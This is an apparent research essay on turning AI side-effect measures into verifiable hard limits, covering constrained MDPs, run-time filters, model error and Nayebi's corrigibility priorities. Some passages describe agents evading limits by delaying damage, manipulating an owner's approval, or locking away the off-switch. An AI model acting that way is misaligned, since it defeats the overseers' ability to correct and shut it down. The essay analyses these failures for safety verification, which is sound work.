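The number of states had much less effect. When the reward depended on only two attributes of the state, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of policies from about 3 to 11, and the search took only 5 seconds. By contrast, the computation needed for relative reachability grows with the square of the number of states. A guarantee over a class of goals is therefore most practical when a few features describe everything people might care about, even if the model is fairly large.

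*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) speeds up the search for nondominated policies by orders of magnitude. Each of these policies is optimal in one region of the class, and the algorithm computes the region's borders and crosses each one into the neighboring region. The running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, which the algorithm does not reduce.

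A verifier can also stop early and still have a sound bound. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, keep only some of the nondominated policies and compute ε, the most by which the best of them falls short of the optimal value anywhere in the class. This is again a difference of two convex functions. They split the class into regions in which one kept policy is best. Within each region the subtracted function is linear, so the shortfall is largest at a corner. The algorithm computes the optimal value at these corners, adds the policy that removes the largest shortfall, and repeats. In their tests on small MDPs, 500 policies reduced ε to well under 1% of its initial value, and 2,000 reduced it to nearly 0.1%. If the verifier calculates a worst loss of 0.4 using only the kept policies, and ε is 0.05, the true worst loss is at most 0.45.

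The same splitting works on the loss. With one unit of fuel, the medicine is the better errand when *w* is above 0.5, and the letter is better when *w* is below 0.5. These two regions have corners at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the loss is worst at 0.5.

Step-by-step methods are less suitable. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020), Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes optimise minimax regret exactly if the uncertainties in different parts of the model are independent, but only approximately if they are coupled. With mixtures of features, the uncertainties are coupled because one weight for the vase affects the reward in every state where the vase is intact. Regan and Boutilier had avoided the step-by-step approach because it would let an adversary choose a new reward at each stage, as if the owner cared about her vase on some steps and not on others.

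Two papers from August 2026 consider uncertain transitions instead of uncertain rewards. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that finding a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard even for a finite list of MDPs. The proof also uses 3-SAT, with one MDP for each clause. Checking a given policy against such a list is easy because the verifier can take the MDPs one at a time. But *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the transition probabilities can lie anywhere in a continuous range, even certifying the maximum regret of a given policy is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

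### Asking about the worst goal

The search for the worst loss also produces the reward function that causes it. Regan and Boutilier call this function the witness and use it to choose yes-or-no questions for the user, such as whether a certain reward is at least 0.3. Each answer removes part of the class. They found that if the questions focus on what affects regret, a very imprecise reward function is often enough to find a good or optimal policy.

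A verifier could do the same with lost options, starting with a broad class of goals and showing the owner the witness. This would partly answer Turner and colleagues' objection that designers can't write down a reasonable class in advance. For the agent making an omelette, the witness might be the goal of keeping the eggs whole. If the owner says she will never want that more than the omelette, the verifier tightens the limit on the eggs' weight. The next witness might be the goal of keeping the worktop unscorched, which she does want.

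However, the owner has to answer before she knows which answers the agent's developers want. If the developers choose which goals to exclude after seeing which ones their agent fails, they can always end up with a class that it passes. The certificate should therefore list every exclusion and who made it. The questions are also limited to features in the model, so an owner whose vase has been swapped for a perfect copy would never see a witness about it.

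## Can the measures serve as hard limits instead of weighted penalties?

In the original papers, the agent maximizes the task reward minus a weighted penalty for lost options, so it will accept any loss if the reward is high enough. A certificate needs a hard limit on that loss, one that holds however high the reward is.

### What a weight leaves open

In the vase world, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal takes the detour only if the penalty weight is above about 0.213. If the designers multiply the reward by ten, the weight has to be above about 2.13, so a weight of 1 no longer protects the vase. A limit of 0.1 on the relative reachability penalty of each step works for any task reward, because it allows the detour (0.038 per step) and forbids walking through the vase (0.542).

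The highest usable weight also rises, from 12.5 to 125, because the agent will accept a larger penalty for moving at all when the reward is larger. At either reward, the highest usable weight is about 59 times the lowest. If the rewards for two tasks differ by more than a factor of about 59, no single weight works for both.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar argument about deep learning in general. A penalty coefficient sets a trade-off, not the level of the constraint, so finding an acceptable one takes trial and error, and each trial can be a full training run. Krakovna and colleagues searched this way and judged the weights by a performance function that was hidden from the agent and represented what the designers actually wanted. If designers had such a function for a stranger's house, they could use it as the reward. Adjusting the weight during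 operation, as in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoids the search but limits only how often bad outcomes happen in the long run, not how bad any one is.

A weight does imply a limit if the agent is exactly optimal. Suppose that doing nothing earns no reward and no penalty. The optimal agent must then score at least zero, so

β × expected total penalty ≤ expected total reward

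where β is the penalty weight. If the total reward can't exceed 1, a weight of 10 keeps the expected total penalty at or below 0.1. If the reward is ten times as high, the same weight guarantees only a total of at most 1, which doesn't rule out breaking the vase. The verifier would also have to prove that the agent is optimal, or bound how far it falls short. It is usually easier to check the limit directly.

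### Per step, in total, on average or with certainty

Research on safe reinforcement learning offers several kinds of limit. A constrained MDP assigns a cost to each step as well as a reward, and the agent maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total cost within a limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes this from a limit on the probability that the total exceeds a threshold, and from instantaneous limits, which must hold at every step. The strictest limit on a total has to hold with probability 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as

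P( Σ over steps t of γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ ) = 1

where c is the cost of a step and ξ is the budget. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares this limit with limits on single steps and with sets of forbidden states, and requires all of them to hold even during training.

The table applies these limits to three policies in the vase world. The cost is the relative reachability penalty, and the totals use a discount factor of 0.9:

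| Limit | Take the detour | Take the detour, but walk through the vase 2% of the time | Pace between A and C forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step above 0.1 | pass | fail | pass |
| Expected total at most 0.1 | pass (0.072) | pass (0.082) | fail (0.38) |
| Total above 0.1 with probability at most 0.05 | pass | pass | fail |
| Total never above 0.1 | pass | fail | fail |

An agent that maximises reward will go right up to the limit if that earns it more reward. Under the limit on the expected total, its best policy is to walk through the vase about 6% of the time, because this brings the expected total to exactly 0.1. Its reward rises only from 0.9 to 0.906. An agent with a penalty weight of 1 would never break the vase for such a small gain.

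*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which a limit on average damage leads to damage that varies widely between runs. One action brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and the other ends the run. If damage must stay within a budget of, say, 5 units in every run, the optimal policy does exactly 5 units of damage each time. If only expected damage must stay within the budget, the paper's optimal policy chooses the harmful action with probability 5/6 at every step. It does no damage in one run out of six, but more than 10 units in 13% of runs. Both policies earn an average of 5 units of reward.

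A limit on an expected cost can also enforce a limit on a probability, but *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the two are not equivalent. Suppose the cost is 1 for every step on which the vase is broken. The expected cost is then at least the probability that the vase ever breaks, so keeping the expected cost below 0.01 keeps the probability below 0.01 too. But a policy that breaks the vase at once with probability 0.005 and then continues for 100 steps has an expected cost of 0.5, so it fails the limit on cost even though it meets the limit on probability. A verifier can avoid this by counting only the step that breaks the vase. Since the vase can break only once, the expected cost then equals the probability.

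Discounting lets an agent evade any limit on a total by delaying the damage. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent can stand still for 17 steps and then break the vase, and its discounted total is only 0.09. The survey's formula requires a discount factor below 1, so an agent can always evade the limit this way if the run is long enough. To limit the overall loss, a verifier should add up the loss at each step without discounting.

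### A budget for small losses

When a model records only how many of twenty vases are broken, breaking each vase scores about 0.048. A limit of 0.1 per step therefore lets the agent break all twenty over several steps, but a limit of 0.1 on the sum over all steps lets it break only two.

If the world doesn't change by itself, such a budget also limits the overall loss since the start. The stepwise baseline is then simply the previous state, so for any target state *x*

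R(s₀; x) − R(s_T; x) = Σ over steps t of [ R(sₜ₋₁; x) − R(sₜ; x) ] ≤ Σ over steps t of max( R(sₜ₋₁; x) − R(sₜ; x), 0 )

Here s₀ is the starting state and s_T the final one. Averaging over all targets turns the right-hand side into the sum of the stepwise penalties. The same argument works for absolute changes in the optimal values that AUP uses, but only if the divisor is the same at every step.

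The budget should use undiscounted reachability, because the detour then uses up none of it. With discounting, the detour's two steps use up 0.076 of a budget of 0.1, and the agent can't take a third step after reaching the goal.

A budget doesn't correct a measure that gives too little weight to later losses. If the model records which of the twenty vases are broken, the *k*th break adds 1/2ᵏ to the measure. Suppose four vases were already broken when the agent arrived. Breaking the other sixteen adds less than 1/16 in total, so the agent can break them all within a budget of 0.1. Dividing by the number of states reachable when the agent arrived, instead of by the total number of states, would solve this problem, because the agent's first break would then add 1/2.

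Small risks add up in the same way. If each trip past the vase breaks it with probability 0.01, the expected loss per trip is 0.006, and a limit of 0.1 per step would never stop the agent. A budget of 0.1 for the total expected loss allows 16 trips, after which the probability that the vase has broken is about 0.15.

Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, as long as both outcomes share the same random draw. An agent can therefore always meet a per-step limit by doing nothing, and can always stop once it has used up its budget. Under the initial inaction baseline, doing nothing may not keep the agent within the limit. For example, an agent that has set the vase rocking will exceed the limit unless it steadies the vase.

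### Blocking actions at run time

Because there is always a permitted action, a limit can also work as a filter. Krakovna and colleagues mention earlier methods that stop the agent from taking actions that would make the starting state too hard to reach. A filter based on relative reachability would look up each proposed action's loss and, if it is above the limit or the remaining budget, replace the action with doing nothing. In the vase world, the filter needs a list of only eight moves and their losses.

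The filter works for any agent, including one that nobody has examined, just as a ban on the two moves through the vase does. The verifier can use a proven upper bound on each loss instead of the exact value. The filter may then block some harmless actions, but it never allows an action whose loss is above the limit.

When outcomes are random, the filter has to count each action's worst possible outcome against the budget to keep the total within it in every run. It would then stop the agent from using a corridor where each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the vase. If the filter counts the expected loss instead, the agent can use the corridor, but the budget limits only the expected total.

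A filter also doesn't make the agent useful. An agent trained without the filter might keep trying to walk through the vase and never leave the start, but training it with the filter in place would let it learn the detour. For a car on a winding road, replacing a blocked action with doing nothing could cause a crash, so the filter would need a better fallback.

### Room for the omelette

Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty to a constraint because a ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Their objection rules out a limit that treats all irreversible changes alike. With a graded measure, designers can set the limit high enough to allow making an omelette but low enough to forbid breaking a vase.

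Whether such a budget exists depends on the scores. Suppose a model of a kitchen records the number of whole eggs, from 0 to 12, and whether the vase is intact, which gives 26 states. Using two eggs for an omelette makes four of these states unreachable, for an undiscounted loss of 0.15. Breaking the vase makes 13 unreachable, for a loss of 0.5. A budget of 0.2 allows the omelette and protects the vase. But if the model records each egg separately, the loss is 0.75 for using two eggs and 0.5 for breaking the vase. Every budget that allows the omelette then allows the agent to break the vase instead. Designers could fix this by giving the eggs less weight, but the measure was meant to avoid the need for them to decide what matters.

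A budget also allows side effects regardless of what the agent gains from them. Within a budget of 0.2, the agent may drop two eggs on the floor to reach another room one second sooner. A weighted penalty discourages such waste, so it makes sense to use both a budget and a penalty. The certificate would then depend only on the budget, so a badly chosen weight would make the agent wasteful or timid without invalidating the guarantee.

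*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) limits the loss of task reward instead of the side effects. The agent minimises side effects while keeping its task reward within a certain distance, called the slack, of the best possible. If the slack is 15% of the reward, an agent in the vase world takes the detour, which lowers its reward by 10%. If the slack is 5%, it has to walk through the vase at least half the time. An agent told to make an omelette breaks the eggs it needs and spares the vase. This handles both of the original examples, but it doesn't limit the damage, so the agent would break the vase if the only way to the goal led through it.

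### Putting the limit first

Designers can instead use a lexicographic ordering, in which they optimise the side-effect measure first and use task performance only to choose among the policies that tie for best on it. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) shows how to compute such policies for two pairs of objectives. The method removes every choice that isn't optimal for the first objective from the model, then optimises a modified version of the second in what is left. This takes polynomial time and two calls to a standard model checker such as Storm or PRISM.

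The same idea works well in the vase world with undiscounted reachability. The lowest possible loss is 0, so the first stage removes the two moves through the vase, and the second stage selects the detour. With discounting, every move has some loss, so the first stage leaves only the option of doing nothing. Strict priority amounts to a limit of zero, which forbids the omelette with or without discounting. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives the general rule that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where people would accept no trade-off, and suggests keeping an AI system inside a sandbox as a possible use.

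Learning such policies by trial and error is harder. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) proves that its algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies, and also uses them to impose safety constraints. But *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes earlier approaches as heuristics without theoretical guarantees, and reports that some have trouble reaching the goal.

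### Nayebi's five priorities

Nayebi applies a priority ordering to a whole agent to make it corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. In order of priority, the agent should wait for human approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, have little impact, and do its task. The impact term is the belief-based version of AUP.

Formally, the agent still maximises a weighted sum. Large gaps between the weights α₁ to α₅ are meant to make it behave as if the order were strict:

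α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c) × α₅

Here B is the largest possible magnitude of the task utility, and *c* is the smallest nonzero impact an action can have.

The third condition turns a weight into a limit. The task utilities of two outcomes can differ by at most 2B, so task utility can never outweigh an impact above 2Bα₅/α₄ when the agent could have had none. If B is 1 and the weights are 200, 102, 101, 100 and 1, this threshold is 0.02. Multiplying the task utility by ten raises the threshold to 0.2, so any certificate would have to include B.

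When outcomes are uncertain, *c* can be extremely small, since an action may have a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the vase, and the weights would then have to be enormous. Nayebi proposes rounding every impact up to the next multiple of a fixed increment, or ignoring impacts below a margin τ. The second option is close to a limit per step. With the weights above and a margin of 0.05, the agent might still accept an impact of up to 0.07 for the sake of its task.

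Nayebi's first theorem covers a single decision. If the weights satisfy the conditions, every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the off-switch alone, tells the truth and has zero impact. The zero-impact result can hold only if zero impact is possible. Suppose one of the auxiliary functions measures whether the eggs are whole, and the agent asks its owner whether it may make an omelette. If she agrees, the eggs break and the impact isn't zero. Since impact outranks the task, the agent would prefer whichever truthful message is most likely to make her refuse.

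The second theorem allows for errors. The probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an impact is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error)

where Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ measure how comfortably the weights satisfy the three conditions. With the weights above and *c* = 0.1, they are 96, 100 and 8. If each of the five terms is accurate to within 0.001, the weighted sum can be off by 0.504, and even with perfect planning the bound is 29%. To get below 3%, each term has to be accurate to within 0.0001. The paper's abstract speaks of mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error in any possible history, which is much harder to establish for a learned function.

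For several decisions in a row, the third theorem adds the requirement that each Δ exceed

2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)

This requirement is almost impossible to satisfy. Δ₃ is always less than α₄, while the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights are each larger than α₄. The requirement can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means the discount factor γ must be below 1/9. An agent with such a low discount factor would give almost no weight to anything beyond its next step. The bound also grows by a factor of 1/γ with each additional step, so with a discount factor of 0.1, five steps multiply the errors by about 11,000. An agent that plans ahead might still behave well, but this theorem can't guarantee it.

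### Does the impact term measure options?

AUP compares the most the agent could still achieve for each auxiliary reward, while Nayebi's term compares only the expected value of each auxiliary function in the next state. The difference matters for options that nobody is currently using. Suppose a vase is empty, and the auxiliary function is 1 when the vase holds flowers and 0 otherwise. If the agent breaks the vase, the function is 0 before and after, so Nayebi's term measures zero impact. AUP would register the loss, because the agent could have put flowers in the vase before and now can't.

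Designers can avoid this by choosing auxiliary functions that themselves measure what is attainable. One of Nayebi's own examples is the highest probability that the agent ends up switched off within *k* steps, if the agent does nothing and everyone else does whatever makes this most likely. This function has the further advantage of measuring what other people can do, not just what the agent can do. Nayebi sets *k* to 1 "for maximum stringency", but if the switch takes two steps to reach, the probability is 0 from the beginning, and the agent could lock the door to the switch without lowering it. With *k* = 2, locking the door would lower the probability.

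A verifier with an explicit world model could use the reachability of each state as an auxiliary function. Nayebi's term then becomes a version of relative reachability that counts both gains and losses, and its value for breaking the vase is 0.580. The proofs of the first two theorems still apply because they don't depend on which auxiliary functions are used.

### What can be decided in advance

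Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops (the halting problem). An agent could run any program and disable its off-switch once the program stops, so predicting whether it will disable the switch would mean solving the halting problem. The result doesn't apply to a fixed policy in a finite explicit model, because the verifier can check every state the policy can reach.

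Nayebi states that a verifier can decide in randomised polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within a limited number of steps is exactly zero. The verifier could also prove the answer to others without revealing the model's weights or any user data. The first claim seems too strong, because a policy that breaks the vase in one run out of a million has a 99.9% chance of passing 1,000 simulated runs. A thousand runs without a violation show only, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a violation is below 0.3%.

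Cleverer algorithms are unlikely to help in general, because deciding whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Suppose the environment sets each variable to true or false at random, and the agent disables its off-switch if the assignment satisfies every clause. The probability of a violation is then zero exactly when no assignment satisfies them all. A method that always answered in randomised polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in randomised polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do. Such a method is much more plausible for checking that the probability is below a stated threshold. If the model lists its states, a search can settle even the exact question in time proportional to the size of the model. In the vase world, for example, the search would find that an agent that takes the detour and then stays at the goal visits only A, C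 and B, and that neither of its two moves breaks the vase.

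## What is the guarantee worth if the world model is wrong?

A search can prove that an agent taking the detour spares the vase in the five-state model. In a real room, a loose floorboard on the detour might sometimes shake the vase off its stand, and the proof would then hold only for the model. In this case the model has the right states but some wrong transition probabilities. That is a different problem from a model whose states omit a distinction, such as whether a vase is the original or a copy.

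### How an error of one in a thousand grows

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Suppose nobody can repair a broken vase, but the model gives each attempt a 0.001 chance of success. The total variation distance between the model's distribution and the true one is then 0.001 for each attempt. The true reachability of the intact vase is 0, but in the model its reachability R is γ × (0.001 + 0.999 × R), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, R is about 0.09.

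The standard bound on such errors, known as the simulation lemma, is εγ/(1 − γ) for a total variation distance of ε, or 0.099 here. It is the same formula as for merged states, and it counts a further ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the true and modelled distributions still overlap. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε of the overlap, so after *t* steps at least (1 − ε)ᵗ remains. For values between 0 and 1, this gives

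error ≤ γε / (1 − γ + γε)

No smaller bound is possible, and the vase that nobody can mend reaches it exactly. With ε = 0.001, the two bounds are:

| Discount factor | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.090 |
| 0.996 | 0.249 | 0.199 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.500 |
| 1 | none | 1 |

In the last row, the model includes a chance of mending the vase that doesn't exist in reality. However small that chance is, an agent that can try forever is certain to succeed in the model, so the verifier would report that breaking the vase loses nothing. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, because the bound is tight, any improvement has to come from how people train the model, not from better analysis of the error.

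A penalty compares two reachabilities, so its error can be up to twice the error in a single reachability, or 0.18 with a discount factor of 0.99. A certified loss of at most 0.1 would then prove only that the true loss is at most 0.28. The errors can be larger for AUP. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, optimal values can be as high as 250, and an error of 0.001 in the probabilities can change an optimal value by about 50.

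By comparison, the probability that the vase breaks within the next ten steps can be off by at most 0.01. Model errors can affect measures of lasting options more, because these measures depend on what the agent could do over a long time. A discount factor close to 1 gives late losses their proper weight, but it also makes the measures more sensitive to model errors.

### Computing over a set of models

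Modellers who don't know a probability can give a range instead. An interval MDP has a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability, and a robust MDP allows sets of other shapes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation as a game in which the agent chooses actions and a second player, called nature, chooses probabilities from the set. The result is a lower bound on what the agent can achieve if nature works against it, and an upper bound if nature helps.

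When each transition probability is specified as an interval, the worst case is easy to compute. The program first gives each outcome its lowest allowed probability. It then assigns the remaining probability to the outcomes in order from worst to best for the agent, filling each to its upper limit before moving to the next. Suppose each attempt to set a toppled vase upright succeeds with probability between 0.02 and 0.04, breaks the vase with probability between 0.005 and 0.02, and otherwise leaves it toppled. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reachability of the upright vase is 0.40 in the worst case, where both probabilities are 0.02, and 0.73 in the best case, where the probability of success is 0.04 and that of breakage is 0.005.

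The ranges can come from data. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.8 million observations are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.001 with 95% confidence. Rare events need far fewer. After 3,000 trips without a broken vase, we can say with the same confidence that the risk per trip is at most about 0.001.

This method treats the uncertainty for each state and action as independent of the rest. If one unknown, such as the friction of the floor, affects many states, even computing the worst-case value of a given policy is NP-hard in general. The verifier can still treat the ranges as independent, which keeps the bounds sound but makes them looser.

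A more serious assumption for option measures is that the modellers know which transitions exist. Suilen and colleagues explain that robust methods often require each transition to be either possible in every model or impossible in all of them, although methods for intervals can avoid this requirement. But whether damage is reversible depends on which transitions are possible. After 3,000 failed attempts to mend a vase, the chance of success could still be anything from 0 to about 0.001, so without discounting, the reachability of the intact vase could be anything from 0 to 1.

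To be safe, a verifier should count every route in the baseline state that nobody has ruled out, but count a route in the agent's current state only if there is evidence that it works. Otherwise, if the modellers wrongly believe that a back door is sealed, the agent can block it without any measured loss.

### The baseline and the agent share one world

An upper bound on the loss is an upper bound at the baseline state minus a lower bound at the current state. With a set of models, the upper bound comes from the most favourable model and the lower bound from the least favourable, although only one of them can be true. If the agent is next to the toppled vase and does nothing, the two states are identical and the loss is 0. But the bound on the loss is 0.73 − 0.40 = 0.33, so a verifier with a limit of 0.1 would reject the agent.

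Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, found the same problem in a different setting. They wanted to replace a policy already in use, for example at a hospital, with one that is guaranteed to do at least as well. The standard test compares the new policy's worst case with the old policy's best case. When the model is uncertain enough, even the old policy fails this test against itself. They propose evaluating both policies in the same model and looking for the model in which the new policy compares worst:

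min over models P of [ value of new policy in P − value of old policy in P ]

The old policy now always scores 0 against itself. But finding the worst model is NP-hard, even if uncertainty is independent across states. The problem becomes tractable if the old policy's transition probabilities are known exactly, because its value is then a constant. Petrik and colleagues make this assumption as an approximation, arguing that people usually have plenty of data on a policy they already follow.

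That approximation is less helpful for lost options. People may know well what happens in a room when the robot does nothing, but the measure also depends on what the robot could do from the resulting state, which involves actions nobody has tried there.

The earlier shortcut of returning to the baseline state solves the problem for reversible actions, because it holds in every model. If *L* is the lowest reachability of the baseline state from the current state in any model, and *U* is the highest reachability of the goal from the baseline state, then

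loss ≤ (1 − L) × U

Suppose the agent takes one step away from the toppled vase and can always step back. Then L = 0.99 and U = 0.73, so the loss is at most about 0.007. Using a separate model for each state would again give 0.33. The shortcut requires only a reliable way back, so there is no need to search for a shared worst model.

For irreversible actions, the verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the range of an uncertain probability into smaller parts and bounding the loss separately in each. If the vase breaks with a known probability of 0.01 per attempt and the chance of success is between 0.02 and 0.04, the bound for doing nothing is 0.17. Splitting that range into ten equal parts lowers the bound to 0.024. But with six unknown probabilities, splitting each range into ten parts gives a million combinations to check.

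### Dickson's objections and Ammann's reply

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs about models will not provide strong guarantees about AI in the physical world any time soon. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but the proof covered only bugs in the code, not whether the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only to about 40%. Self-driving cars also use formal methods, but none comes with a proof that it won't crash.

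Dickson adds that nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail, and that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the actual machine matches the description. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case about biology, where researchers don't know what 40% of human RNA does.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) argues that an inexact model can still support a guarantee if it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Such a model doesn't need complete starting conditions either. Ammann also proposes monitoring the system during operation and switching to a backup controller if observations contradict the model.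 To show that a proof belongs to a particular machine, developers could combine cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be tight enough to be useful. He supports runtime monitoring but says it would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This second objection seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring tests the model. The first objection is empirical and has some force for option measures. An upper bound on temperature is enough to rule out overheating, but a limit on lost options needs bounds in both directions. As the toppled vase example shows, a model can be sound and still so loose that even doing nothing would not be approved.

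Monitoring is also less useful for option measures, because it covers only what the agent does. A robot that always takes the detour provides no evidence about whether a broken vase can be mended, even though the measured loss depends on whether it can. If the model wrongly assigns zero probability to the vase breaking, monitoring reveals the mistake only when the vase breaks.

Ammann's suggestion about backup controllers fits much better. The verifier only has to prove that the system will stay, for the next few steps, in states from which the backup controller can recover, rather than that the main controller is safe forever. This is a simple option measure whose only goal is reaching a safe region. The short horizon limits how much errors in the model can grow, and the backup controller provides a way back to safety. But the guarantee covers only the ability to return to safety, not the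 other options people may care about.

### Where explicit models are trustworthy

Ammann expects guaranteed-safe AI to work best in well-understood, non-chaotic domains, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Chatbots are a poor fit because natural language is too open-ended. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates choose closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but cite the dangers of general AI when they argue that guarantees are needed.

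A version of this objection applies to option measures. Their designers intended them for places where nobody can list every harmful effect, such as a stranger's house, but reliable models exist mainly where engineers already know a lot about what can go wrong. Still, engineers can know the rules of an environment without knowing all their consequences. In the Soko-coin grids, the rules for pushing boxes are simple, but it takes planning to see which pushes make a box impossible to retrieve. An option measure can detect such losses without anyone having to list them in advance.

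Software sandboxes are the most promising case because the code determines what each command does, and developers can test whether a backup restores a deleted file. The model can still be wrong if the sandbox has a security flaw, and the model doesn't cover effects outside the sandbox, such as an email the agent has sent.

Recent funding has also moved towards software. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency says its Safeguarded AI programme cancelled a plan to fund specialised machine learning because general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The programme, which Ammann now directs, also dropped a planned second round of applications that combine software with physical systems, and is funding eight cybersecurity projects instead. Their goals range from containing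 AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

The agency's stated reasons for the change are urgency and faster feedback, not a failure to model the physical world. But the programme will now produce less evidence about physical models than originally planned. Its theory teams are still working on a language for sound overapproximations. According to Ammann's May 2026 thesis, the language should represent uncertainty both with and without known probabilities. Ammann also expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. This partly supports Dickson, who expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models.

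Physical networks and warehouses are intermediate cases. In a power grid, engineers know which lines connect which stations, so a verifier can check which customers would still have power after a switch opens. For pharmaceutical supply chains, a team in Ammann's programme has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes. A warehouse has a fixed layout and many repeated movements. If a hundred robots each pass the same corner 500 times a day, it takes them less than an hour and a half to make the 3,000 trips needed to bound a small risk.

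A household robot that passes a vase ten times a day needs 300 days to make 3,000 trips. By then the owner may have moved the furniture or bought a dog, in which case the earlier trips no longer show how likely the vase is to break.
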